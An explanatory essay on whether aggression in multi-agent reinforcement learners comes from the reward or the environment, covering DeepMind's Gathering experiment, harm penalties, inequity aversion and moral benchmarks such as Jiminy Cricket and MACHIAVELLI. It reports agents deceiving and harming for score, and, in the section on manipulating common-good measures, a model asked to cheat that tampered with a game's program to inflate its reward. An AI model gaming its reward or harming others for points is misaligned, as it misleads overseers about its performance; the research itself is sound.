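# Whether learning agents become aggressive because of their reward or because of their environment

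## The apple-gathering experiment and the terms of the dispute

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. When several programs learn this way in a shared environment, some come to block, sabotage or disable each other, even when the score includes no points for doing so. Some researchers attribute this to the score, because it doesn't penalize harm. Others attribute it to the environment, which may have too few resources for all of them. The cause matters in practice because it affects whether to change the score or the environment.

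Much of the argument goes back to Gathering, a small computer game about apples. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built it at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Researchers still use it. Gallego (2026), for example, had language models write programs that play a ten-player version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

### The rules of Gathering

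Two players move around a grid on which some squares hold apples. A player who collects an apple receives a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" the rival, which removes it from the game for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses points from a tag, so the only benefit of tagging is time alone with the apples.

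At each step a player can move forward, back, left or right, rotate left or right, fire, or stand still. It sees a window of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. In Gallego's version, the waiting times for apples and for tagged players are both 25 steps. The original experiment varied them, and its main results come from that variation.

### What the players learn

Each player is an agent, a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from the results. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In Gathering, the policy came from a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, which was tiny even by the standards of 2017.

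*Learning to Play* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent acts and the environment changes state and returns a reward. The dispute over aggression requires separating the reward from everything else outside the agent. The reward function is the scoring rule that training maximises, in this case one point per apple. The environment is the rest, including how fast apples regrow, what the beam does, how long a tagged player stays away, and what the other player does.

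The agent maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues used a default γ of 0.99, so an apple one step away counts as 0.99 of an apple now, and an apple a hundred steps away counts as about 0.37.

An agent that looks ahead in this way will value situations that give no reward themselves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the example of a three-cell corridor in which each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and the only reward is one point for entering the last cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the middle cell is worth 0.976 and the first cell is worth 0.857, entirely because the agent can go on to reach the last cell from them.

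Tagging acquires its value in the same manner. The agents in Gathering were deep Q-networks, which estimate, for each available action, the total discounted reward that will follow from it. Call that estimate Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. After an action brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in s′).

When an agent lands the second hit on its rival, the immediate reward r is zero. But the new situation contains apples and no competitor, and if the network has learned that such situations lead to many apples, its estimate for firing goes up. The agent can therefore learn to fire even though nothing in the procedure refers to harm. Early in training the hits are accidental, because the agents begin by choosing all their actions at random. The share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten.

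### Two learners at once

A Markov game is the formal model for two agents in the same world. It has a set of shared states, which change according to the agents' combined actions, and a separate reward for each agent. A one-shot game in which one person picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column is the special case with a single state.

The standard solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for all the agents in it.

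Learning agents do not necessarily reach an equilibrium. In Gathering, each agent learned independently and treated its rival as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct while the rival's policy stays fixed, but not when both agents are learning, because each agent's environment then changes as the other improves. He also lists impossibility results showing that independent learners like these have no general guarantee of converging to a Nash equilibrium.

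Leibo and colleagues knew this and accepted it. Their stated aim was to describe the social effects that emerge when agents follow a particular learning rule. In a blog post on the same work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) go further, saying that the agents learn to behave rationally and presenting them as an approximation to the purely self-interested "homo economicus" of economics. The more modest reading fits the method better, because the Gathering experiment shows only what one learning rule produced under certain conditions. Agents that reason about each other, or that can make agreements, might behave differently.

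### When a game is a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if none do. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the DeepMind blog post describes using two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so both testify, and each serves a year longer than if both had kept silent.

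To state this generally, game theorists give the four outcomes letters. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, P is the punishment each gets when both defect, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. A game counts as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

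- R > P: cooperating together beats defecting together (3 against 1).
- R > S: cooperating together beats being the sucker (3 against 0).
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (6 against 4).
- T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect (here 4 against 3, and 1 against 0).

The fourth condition covers two motives for defection, which the literature calls greed and fear. Greed exists if T > R, because a player then gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Fear exists if P > S, because a player who expects the partner to defect then does better by defecting too. A game can have either motive or both, which gives three classic games. The table shows the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use for each.

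| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

To avoid misunderstanding, *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) uses "greed" and "fear" only for these two differences between payoffs, not for anything a player thinks or feels. The words have the same meaning in Gathering, where saying that an agent defects "out of fear" means that P is larger than S.

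In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both players defect, each gets a payoff of 1. A player who switches to cooperating alone gets 0, so neither switches, even though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

In Gathering, as in most real conflicts, players make many choices rather than one. Sharing the apples or driving a rival off takes hundreds of steps, so Leibo and colleagues applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They called the result a sequential social dilemma. It consists of a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperation, and a separate set that count as defection. Playing a policy from each set against itself and against the other gives the long-run payoffs R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the four conditions from at least one state.

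The definition doesn't specify which policies belong in which set. Cooperation over a thousand steps is a matter of degree, so Leibo and colleagues propose a measure and two cut-off points. For Gathering, the measure is how often a policy fires the beam. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

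Later papers still use the definition. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies it to games in which the players' payoffs differ. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extend it to any number of players. In their version, the group's total reward is higher when an agent cooperates, every agent can sometimes gain by defecting, and all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) runs the 2017 test on language-model agents and produces the two kinds of policy with written role descriptions, one instructing the agent to care about the whole group and the other to care only about its own score.

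### What the experiment found

In the main experiment, two independent deep Q-learners played Gathering for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Leibo and colleagues repeated the training with different apple regrowth times, which controlled how scarce apples were, and different lengths of time that a tagged player stayed out of the game. They call the removal time the conflict cost because it is what the victim loses, but a longer removal benefits the player who fires.

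Agents fired more when apples were scarce or removal lasted long. Where apples were plentiful or a tagged player soon came back, they fired less. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and when further learning changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it. (Larger networks and agents that discounted the future less also fired more.)

An invented example shows why both settings should matter. Suppose the field yields one apple every ten steps and two equally quick players split the harvest, so each gets an apple every twenty steps. If one player removes the other for a hundred steps, it collects ten apples instead of five. At a discount factor of 0.99, the five extra apples are worth about three at the moment of the tag. If lining up the two hits takes ten steps, in which the player would have gathered half an apple, the attack is well worth making. With a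 removal of only ten steps, the gain shrinks to half an apple, which arrives later than the half apple given up, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. And if apples regrow faster than one player can pick them up, the rival's absence adds nothing, however long it lasts. Leibo and colleagues give this last point as their explanation for why even their more patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

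They then tested whether Gathering met their own definition. They classified policies by training history rather than applying the cut-offs on beam use directly. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals counted as defectors. The two groups differed in how much they fired, so this should sort the policies in much the same way, but "defector" in the results refers to a training history. The researchers matched sampled policies against each other for one episode at a time, averaged the rewards until the four payoffs settled, and repeated this for each combination of regrowth and removal time.

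Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear present. Greed in Gathering is the gain from removing a peaceful rival and collecting all the apples. Fear was present because P came out above S. Two aggressive players tended to take turns tagging each other, so each got some time alone on the field, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never did.

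"Aggression" here is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both players are in the game. Dividing by that time corrects for periods when an agent has no opponent to shoot at. The rate counts hits and misses equally. Gallego instead uses a measure from earlier work on shared resources, which he calls peace: the average number of agents that are not tagged out at any moment. An agent that fires constantly but usually misses has a high aggression rate but barely reduces peace. An agent that removes its opponent for a long time with two accurate shots has a low aggression rate but reduces peace much more.

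Between these runs the researchers changed only the environment and kept the reward at one point per apple. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scarcity and removal time can raise or lower aggression when the reward is fixed. It does not show what a penalty for tagging would have done, because no run included one.

### The press reading and a reply

Leibo and colleagues described the policies that agents learned when apples were scarce, or when tagged agents were removed for a long time, as "highly aggressive", and newspapers picked up the phrase. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* compared the agents to a person who starts shoving when close to losing a game. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* treated the study as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. ScienceAlert opened with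 Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, and said the system turns aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose".

The agents could not have been responding to the prospect of losing, because the reward counted only an agent's own apples. An agent with fifty apples scored fifty whether its rival had five or a hundred. Revenge is no better an explanation. Leibo told Bloomberg, in a report that TechCentral ran as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intent. Quartz also misreported the 40 million training steps as 40 million rounds of the game, a thousand times too many.

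Some writers noticed the distortion at the time. The blog post *News distortion example* (2017) criticised a *Daily Express* article that warned of humanity's downfall and left out Wolfpack, the study's second game, in which agents learned to hunt together. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) described the finding more accurately in its subtitle, which said that AI will help or turn on each other "depending on the rules". Researchers at Utrecht University were unimpressed by the finding, writing in REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* that of course it all depends on the game, and that the only safe conclusion about the system was that it optimises a function.

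Mike Loukides gave the bluntest reply in *Artificial intelligence* (2017), an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly. He wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. A program that plays a game with lasers will fire lasers, he argued, and nobody should expect it to work out a rule against shooting from first principles, or to suffer a crisis of conscience, unless somebody has programmed a "guilt module" into it. As far as he knew, no such module existed. In his view, machines learn only what people tell them to learn. He allowed that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, never from fright or for fun, and thought this might compare well with humans.

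Loukides is right that there is nothing uncanny in the result, and his essay usefully corrects the headlines, but "nothing at all" goes too far. Every agent in the experiment had the same beam and the same reward, yet some used the beam far more than others, depending on the supply of apples and how long a tagged agent was removed. The fact that shooting was allowed cannot explain that difference. His remark about machines learning what people tell them also needs qualifying, because nobody told these agents to tag. The researchers rewarded them for collecting apples, and a designer who looked only at the reward function would have found no mention of attack. Tagging followed from that reward together with the rules of the field.

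He concludes, "Don't give your AIs guns." Removing the beam from Gathering would change the environment by taking away an available action, but the reward would still be one point per apple. Elsewhere in the essay, he also suggests changing the agent by teaching an AI what humans are and how to behave differently around them. Morris (2017) also proposed changing the agent, in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, published in *Fortune*. To Morris, the experiment showed that smart robots have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, and he suggested behavioural guidelines that override an agent's narrower goals, or "some form of empathy". Both commentaries appeared within three weeks of the announcement.

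Since then the dispute has settled around three views. According to the first, the reward is at fault, because an agent that isn't penalized for harming others will harm them whenever that brings in more reward. The proposed fix is a harm penalty, a term that lowers an agent's score when it hurts someone. According to the second, the environment is at fault, because its scarcity, available actions and scoring rules make attacking rewarding, and designers should change those until it no longer is. According to the third, competition between capable learners produces aggression by default, so peace, where it occurs, needs an explanation and usually something to maintain it.

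## The view that the reward is at fault, and how harm is penalised

People who blame the reward point out that a Gathering agent loses no reward when a tagged-out rival misses apples. Any way of harming others that brings in a little extra reward is therefore worth learning. On this view, the designer made an error by leaving the harm out of the reward, and can correct it by adding a penalty.

The argument holds even if some such agents stay peaceful. Gathering agents seldom fired at each other when apples were plentiful, but their restraint depended on the supply. A designer can also usually control the score, even when much else can't be changed. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, give the example of a trading program that engages in spoofing, placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they go through. The firm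 that trains the program can't redesign the exchange, but it decides whether to score the program on profit alone.

Some games reward harmful actions. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) labels every morally good or bad action in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. In expert walkthroughs of these games, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely. An agent that trains on such games learns to cause harm because doing so raises its score.

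### Four ways to put a price on harm

The simplest harm penalty is a fixed charge:

r′ = r − c·h

Here r is the ordinary reward, h is 1 if the agent has just harmed another and 0 if not, and c is the size of the penalty. In Gathering, h would be 1 whenever the agent's beam removed its rival. In the earlier example of the apple field, a long removal was worth about three apples at the moment of the tag, so a penalty of four points would make that attack a net loss. The agent learns from the penalty just as it learns from an apple. The estimated value of firing falls, and positions that were valuable only because they led to a hit lose that value too.

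A designer can instead make other agents' rewards part of the agent's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give a two-player agent the utility

U = (1 − w)·(own reward) + w·(partner's reward)

where w is the weight on the partner. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. The effect is easy to work out for the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1). Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4(1 − w). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1. Once w passes a quarter, cooperation is better in both cases, so greed and fear have both disappeared though the game itself is the same.

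Peysakhovich and Lerer were mainly interested in the Stag Hunt, where the only obstacle is fear. Suppose two hunters get 2 each if both hunt, a forager always gets 1, and anyone who hunts alone loses 2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. With w = 0.5 the threshold drops to 37.5 per cent, because the agent now also counts the loss to a partner who hunts alone while it forages. The partner then sees more hunting and becomes more likely to hunt, so the pair can settle on the better outcome even if only one of them has the changed reward. They proved that in two-player games of this kind, a large enough weight in either player makes joint hunting the only stable result of learning.

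The result has limits. When five agents played on a network, making the agent at the centre of a star prosocial helped a great deal, but in a fully connected group even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that with w close to 1 an agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and inefficient for the pair, and they used only weights of 0 and 0.5 in their experiments. Gathering is also mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a selfish agent has no reason to copy a prosocial partner and can exploit it instead.

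Social value orientation is a more flexible version of the same idea. The term comes from psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide resources between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built it into learning agents. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the formula:

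r′ = r − k·|θ* − θ|, where tan θ = (average reward of the others) / (own reward)

The angle θ describes how the rewards are actually split, θ* is the split the designer wants the agent to prefer, and k sets how heavily a deviation is penalised. An agent that earns 6 while the others average 2 has an angle of about 18 degrees. If its target is 45 degrees, an even split, it is penalised for a gap of about 27 degrees. Orientations can also be competitive. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists one that maximises the difference between one's own outcome and other people's, alongside prosocial and altruistic orientations. McKee and colleagues found that agents from populations with mixed orientations learned more general, higher-scoring policies than agents from uniform populations. This complicates the designer's task,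 because the best correction may differ between agents.

A designer who can't say what a tag should cost may still be able to say how many tags are tolerable. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such a cap. The agent maximises its expected reward J subject to the condition that its expected harm H stays at or below a limit d. In practice training often maximises

J − λ·(H − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes along. After each round, λ rises by a small step times (H − d), and it never falls below zero. If the cap is two tags per episode, the agents average five and the step is 0.1, the charge per tag rises by 0.3. If they then average one, it falls by 0.1. The procedure searches for the price that holds harm to the limit, so nobody has to guess it. But the agent can exceed the cap many times while λ is still climbing, and an agent that meets the cap on average may still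 do a lot of harm in a particular episode. Hendrycks and colleagues cite constrained methods among those that keep robots from wrecking expensive hardware. The studies of Cleanup and Harvest, the two games that researchers have used most for this purpose, rely on weights instead.

All of this assumes that the computer can recognise harm when it occurs. In a game with a beam that is trivial, but in a story told in words it isn't, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained a language model to act as a judge. They fine-tuned it on short everyday scenarios with labels for right and wrong. During play, the judge receives each possible action as a sentence beginning with "I" and returns a score f for how immoral the action is. The agent's estimate of the action's value then becomes

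Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − k · (1 if f(a) > τ, otherwise 0)

with τ as the threshold for calling an action immoral. Hendrycks and colleagues set k to 10, large enough to amount to a ban. This is policy shaping, because it acts on the choice of action and leaves the game's reward as it was. The same judge can also trigger a fixed charge on the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a charge on the reward can take account of what an action led to, which is sometimes the only way to tell whether it was wrong.

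### Envy and guilt in Cleanup and Harvest

The most thorough early test of a changed reward among several learners is by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They started from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes in both directions. With N players, the utility of player i is

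U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players j. The α term lowers the agent's utility when others are ahead of it, and the β term does so when it is ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues call these envy and guilt, as shorthand for the two parts of the formula.

Suppose an agent in a group of five has 10 points, one of the others has 20 and the remaining three have 5 each. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, the envy term subtracts (5/4)·10 = 12.5 from the agent's 10 points, and the guilt term subtracts (0.05/4)·15, or about 0.19. The agent's utility is therefore about −2.7, although it has the second-highest score in the group.

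The original model covers a single round of payoffs. In a game that lasts a thousand steps, an agent that had just eaten an apple would count as ahead of everyone else. So Hughes and colleagues compared running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade, instead of individual rewards, and let every agent see everyone's total.

The agents played two five-player games in which each apple was worth one point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in an orchard some distance away. Each episode begins with the river so dirty that no apples grow. Somebody has to leave the orchard and clean, which earns no points, while the others can stay and eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are close by. A bare spot has a 5 per cent chance per step of producing an apple if at least three lie within two squares, 0.5 per cent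 if there is only one, and no chance if there are none. A patch that agents strip bare therefore stays bare for the rest of the episode.

Both games include a fining beam. Hitting another agent takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, while a miss has no penalty. Unlike the beam in Gathering, the fining beam does not remove anyone from play.

Standard learners did badly in both games. Guilt helped most in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others. In Harvest, the right behaviour is to hold back. Holding back is linked much less reliably to equality, and guilt brought only a small improvement.

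Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it helped a great deal in Harvest, where one envious agent among five was enough. It helped because it gives agents a reason to fine others with the beam. In the example above, the agent with 10 points can fine the leader, which lowers the leader's score from 20 to −30 and its own from 10 to 9. A selfish agent would only lose a point by doing this, but the envious agent's utility rises from about −2.7 to about 8.4 because nobody is ahead of it any more. The agents that eat fastest get fined, so they learn to slow down and the apples last.

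Harvest therefore supports the view that the reward is at fault, but with a complication. Changing the reward produced restraint while the environment stayed the same, a comparison missing from the 2017 Gathering experiment, but it did so by giving one agent a reason to attack the rest. If aggression means damaging another agent, the envious agent is often aggressive, and Hughes and colleagues describe the result as grossly inefficient because the group lost so much to fines. They saw the same behaviour in a small side experiment with two players in separate rooms, where the poorer player could press a button to destroy the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, but selfish agents never did because they had nothing to gain.

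The benefit of the envy or guilt signal disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. A selfish agent in Harvest eventually suffers from overeating, but so much later that it has trouble learning the connection. The added terms penalise the agent at the moment of the offence, so part of their apparent moral effect comes from correcting short-sightedness.

Someone still has to choose α and β, and different games needed different mixtures. Du and colleagues describe later work in which an evolutionary process chose such terms instead. Cooperation emerged in the version where whole groups competed with each other, as would be expected, since selection among individuals favours selfish agents.

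### What the text games showed

Jiminy Cricket, the set of 25 annotated text adventures from Hendrycks and colleagues, allows more kinds of harm than Cleanup, which has one beam and one way to shirk. The games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects, and players can steal, poison, vandalise and kill. Each immoral act has a severity from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. The immorality score in the table adds up the severities of acts against others in an episode of at most 100 actions. The basic agent, CALM, uses the small language model GPT-2 to propose actions and Q-learning to choose among them.

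| Agent in Jiminy Cricket | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| CALM, game score only | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Charge of 0.5, learned judge | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Charge of 0.5, human labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Ban, learned judge | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Ban, human labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

With the learned judge and a ban, immorality fell 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent, which doesn't match its figures.) About half of that fall comes from two games, Starcross and Moonmist, and in three others the agent with the judge did slightly more harm than the one without. Replacing the judge with human labels brought immorality close to zero, so most of the remaining harm was due to the judge's mistakes. It answered only 63.4 per cent of a hard set of moral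 questions correctly. The ban also did better than the penalty, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the ban was set at 10 and the penalty at 0.5.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that an artificial conscience can work without a loss in performance, but the last row of the table is some reason for caution. Averaged over the 25 games, every trained agent completed less than 4 per cent, whereas the experts who finished accumulated an immorality of 14.12 on routes that included few unnecessary immoral acts. Some harm is therefore probably necessary later in these games in order to win, and an agent that never gets that far can avoid it without performing any worse.

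MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, made the problem easier to see. In its 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, the player picks from a short list of actions, and labels mark thirteen kinds of wrongdoing as well as gaining power and reducing other characters' wellbeing. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe a scene in which a masked hunter, Sir Percy Renfrew, turns his rifle away from the player, who may shoot him, grab the gun or kick his legs away. Eliminating him is one of the game's achievements, so an agent trained only on achievements has an incentive to shoot.

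Pan and colleagues gave an agent the same type of artificial conscience as in Jiminy Cricket. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that the agent with the conscience behaved better in ten of the thirteen categories but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suspect that the conscience's training examples didn't clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as wrong. Some achievements also require bad behaviour. "Kill a Wish", for instance, requires the player to be very mean to a child.

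*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games. The agent trained only for score collected about 30 per cent of the available points and committed 62 per cent more violations than an agent choosing at random. An agent trained with a harm penalty collected about 28 per cent of the points, but still committed 6 per cent more violations than the random agent, which makes no attempt to avoid harm. The penalty therefore reduced violations by about a third and points by 7 per cent, and this time deception and trespassing fell as well.

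Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need retraining. They took the finished, score-only agent and mixed its preferences with those of a set of judges, one for each kind of wrongdoing:

π(a) = (1 − m)·P_agent(a) + m·P_judge(a)

At m = 0.5, violations dropped to the random level, but points fell from about 30 per cent to under 16. On these figures, the penalty in training achieved nine-tenths of the reduction in violations with about a seventh of the loss in points. Steering at the time of use does let a user choose which harm to avoid and how strictly, but it can also increase harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent with the conscience towards wrongdoing, killing and deception rose nearly to the level of the agent without one.

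By 2023, researchers could also change what an agent pursues much more simply, by telling it what to do. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 play the games with and without an instruction to be kind, honest and not greedy for power. According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, the instruction improved its behaviour in every category except deception, which got marginally worse. GPT-4 behaved best when the researchers also told it not to care about achievements.

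### Fairness, and information instead of a penalty

Research on the weights themselves has continued. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a weight on the partner's reward with a preference for equality. For two agents with non-negative returns, the utility is

U = [(1 − w)·(own return)^ρ + w·(partner's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

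At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls, unequal outcomes count for less. With w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5, while returns of 10 and 0 are worth 2.5. The formula uses the rewards that follow an action, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared rewards already received.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, with a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten trials when they had the combined preference, in two when they were inequity-averse, and in none when they were selfish or trained on the average of both rewards. In the selfish pairs, one agent cleaned and the other ate. Total reward per step was 0.31 for the combined preference, 0.18 for the shared average, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfishness. The combined preference also earned the most in Harvest, at 0.72 against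 0.58 for the next best, though that comparison used a single random seed.

The winning agents gave their partner's return a weight of 0.7 and their own only 0.3, well above the 0.5 at which Peysakhovich and Lerer stopped. Raising the partner's weight much further made rewards and work very unequal again. Wei and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each game, and most of their evidence concerns two agents. They list their agents' tendency to seldom punish free riders as a weakness. In Cleanup, however, the selfish agents also soon stopped fining each other. Firing lost them a point and gained them nothing, so their reward did not need correcting to discourage it.

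Gallego's 2026 study kept the objective fixed and varied the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for ten players in Gathering and Cleanup and revised them three times. In one condition, the models received only the average reward per player after each round. In the other, they also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the episode the rewards come) and peace. The instructions in both conditions were to maximise reward, and the social measures were given as background.

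The extra information made little difference to the total reward in Gathering, where Gemini's programs scored 4.59 with it and 4.58 without. In Cleanup, Gemini's score rose from 1.79 to 2.75 with the extra information, and Claude's rose from 1.14 to 1.37. Gallego's explanation is that a poor score in Cleanup can mean too little cleaning or too much, and the score alone doesn't show which. The extra information helps distinguish them, because low sustainability suggests too little cleaning and low equality suggests too much.

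With the social measures, the models wrote programs that divided the Gathering field into territories and contained no attacks. With the score alone, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. Gallego gives no figures for peace in his main results, so the evidence for this difference in aggression comes from reading the programs. The score was already an average over all ten players, who all ran the same program. In effect each player gave the others' rewards full weight, yet the models still wrote combat routines when they had only the score. A reward that counts everybody evidently doesn't always prevent pointless fighting when the learner has no information about why its score is low.

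### Whether the designer must list every harm

Critics of harm penalties object that a designer can only penalise harms that somebody has thought of. For Jiminy Cricket, students had to learn an obsolete programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code. That work covered only 25 old games, in which every possible event was written down in advance, and no such list exists for a street or a market. Mujtaba and colleagues add that fixed lists of norms are rigid, while values differ between cultures and uses.

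Penalising an incomplete list of harms can also shift agents from one kind of harm to another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase. They attribute this to how the games are written, since the alternative to killing is often lying. The result may be better overall, but a designer who penalised only violence would not notice the increase in deception and spying.

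Including other agents' rewards in an agent's own, with some weight, avoids the need to list harmful acts. In Harvest, eating the last apple in a patch ruins the group, but hardly anyone would think to list it as an attack. An agent that shares in the others' rewards still loses reward for doing it, because their future harvest shrinks. The same applies to blocking a path or leaving the river dirty. This largely answers the objection, and it is the best reason to prefer weights to penalties on specific acts where both are possible.

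However, it works only for losses that appear in somebody's score, and a plain sum can miss even some of those. In the apple-field example, removing the victim for a hundred steps gives the attacker five extra apples and the victim five fewer. At w = 0.5 the gain and the loss cancel out, so only the time spent aiming counts against the attack. A fairness term like that of Wei and colleagues would penalise the attack in this case, but the designer would have to set another number.

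The agent also needs to know what rewards others receive. Hughes and colleagues note that this information may be private, and that training on the group's total reward gets harder as the group grows, because most changes in the total are unrelated to the agent's own actions. Du and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to count only the agents within view. Later work by McKee and colleagues replaces rewards with visible contributions, such as how much each player has cleaned. But the designer must then decide what counts as a contribution, which again requires a list, though a shorter one.

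Measures of the common good can also be manipulated. Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to cheat, and it found five ways to tamper with the game's program. Some raised the reward as much as 59-fold while also improving the social measures. When the others are people, they have no reward function to read, so the designer has to estimate their losses from their actions, their statements or a judge's view of the situation. Each of these estimates can leave out a harm.

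## The view that the environment is at fault, and how incentives are redesigned

People who blame the environment want to change what makes an attack worthwhile and leave the agents' own goals alone, because nobody has to estimate a harm that agents have no reason to commit. Gathering is the obvious example, since the same learners with the same reward fired more or less often depending on how scarce apples were.

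Language models give a similar result. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. Left to themselves, the models achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. The same models, with the same instruction, achieved 80 per cent when they could agree on contracts that made payments depend on what each player did.

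The argument gets stronger when agents compete for users. An agent with a harm penalty gives up some reward, so its owner may replace it with one that has no penalty. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this pressure by increasing each model's share of the population according to the points it earned. Without contracts, a mediator or repeated play, selection drove out the more cooperative models, and cooperation fell from 7 per cent to 2. With any of these, selection raised cooperation to 99 per cent or more. A well-designed environment can therefore keep working as agents get better at pursuing their own interests, whereas a harm penalty protects others only while owners choose to use it.

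### What a designer can change

A learning agent starts attacking when it gains more from doing so than it loses. A designer has several ways to reduce what the agent gains or increase what it loses.

| What changes | Example in an apple game | Effect on what pays |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of resources | Apples regrow faster than one player can collect them | The rival's absence brings no extra apples |
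| Available actions | The players have no beam | This kind of attack is impossible |
| Cost of conflict | Removal is short, or the beam takes a long time to recharge | The attacker gains less or gives up more |
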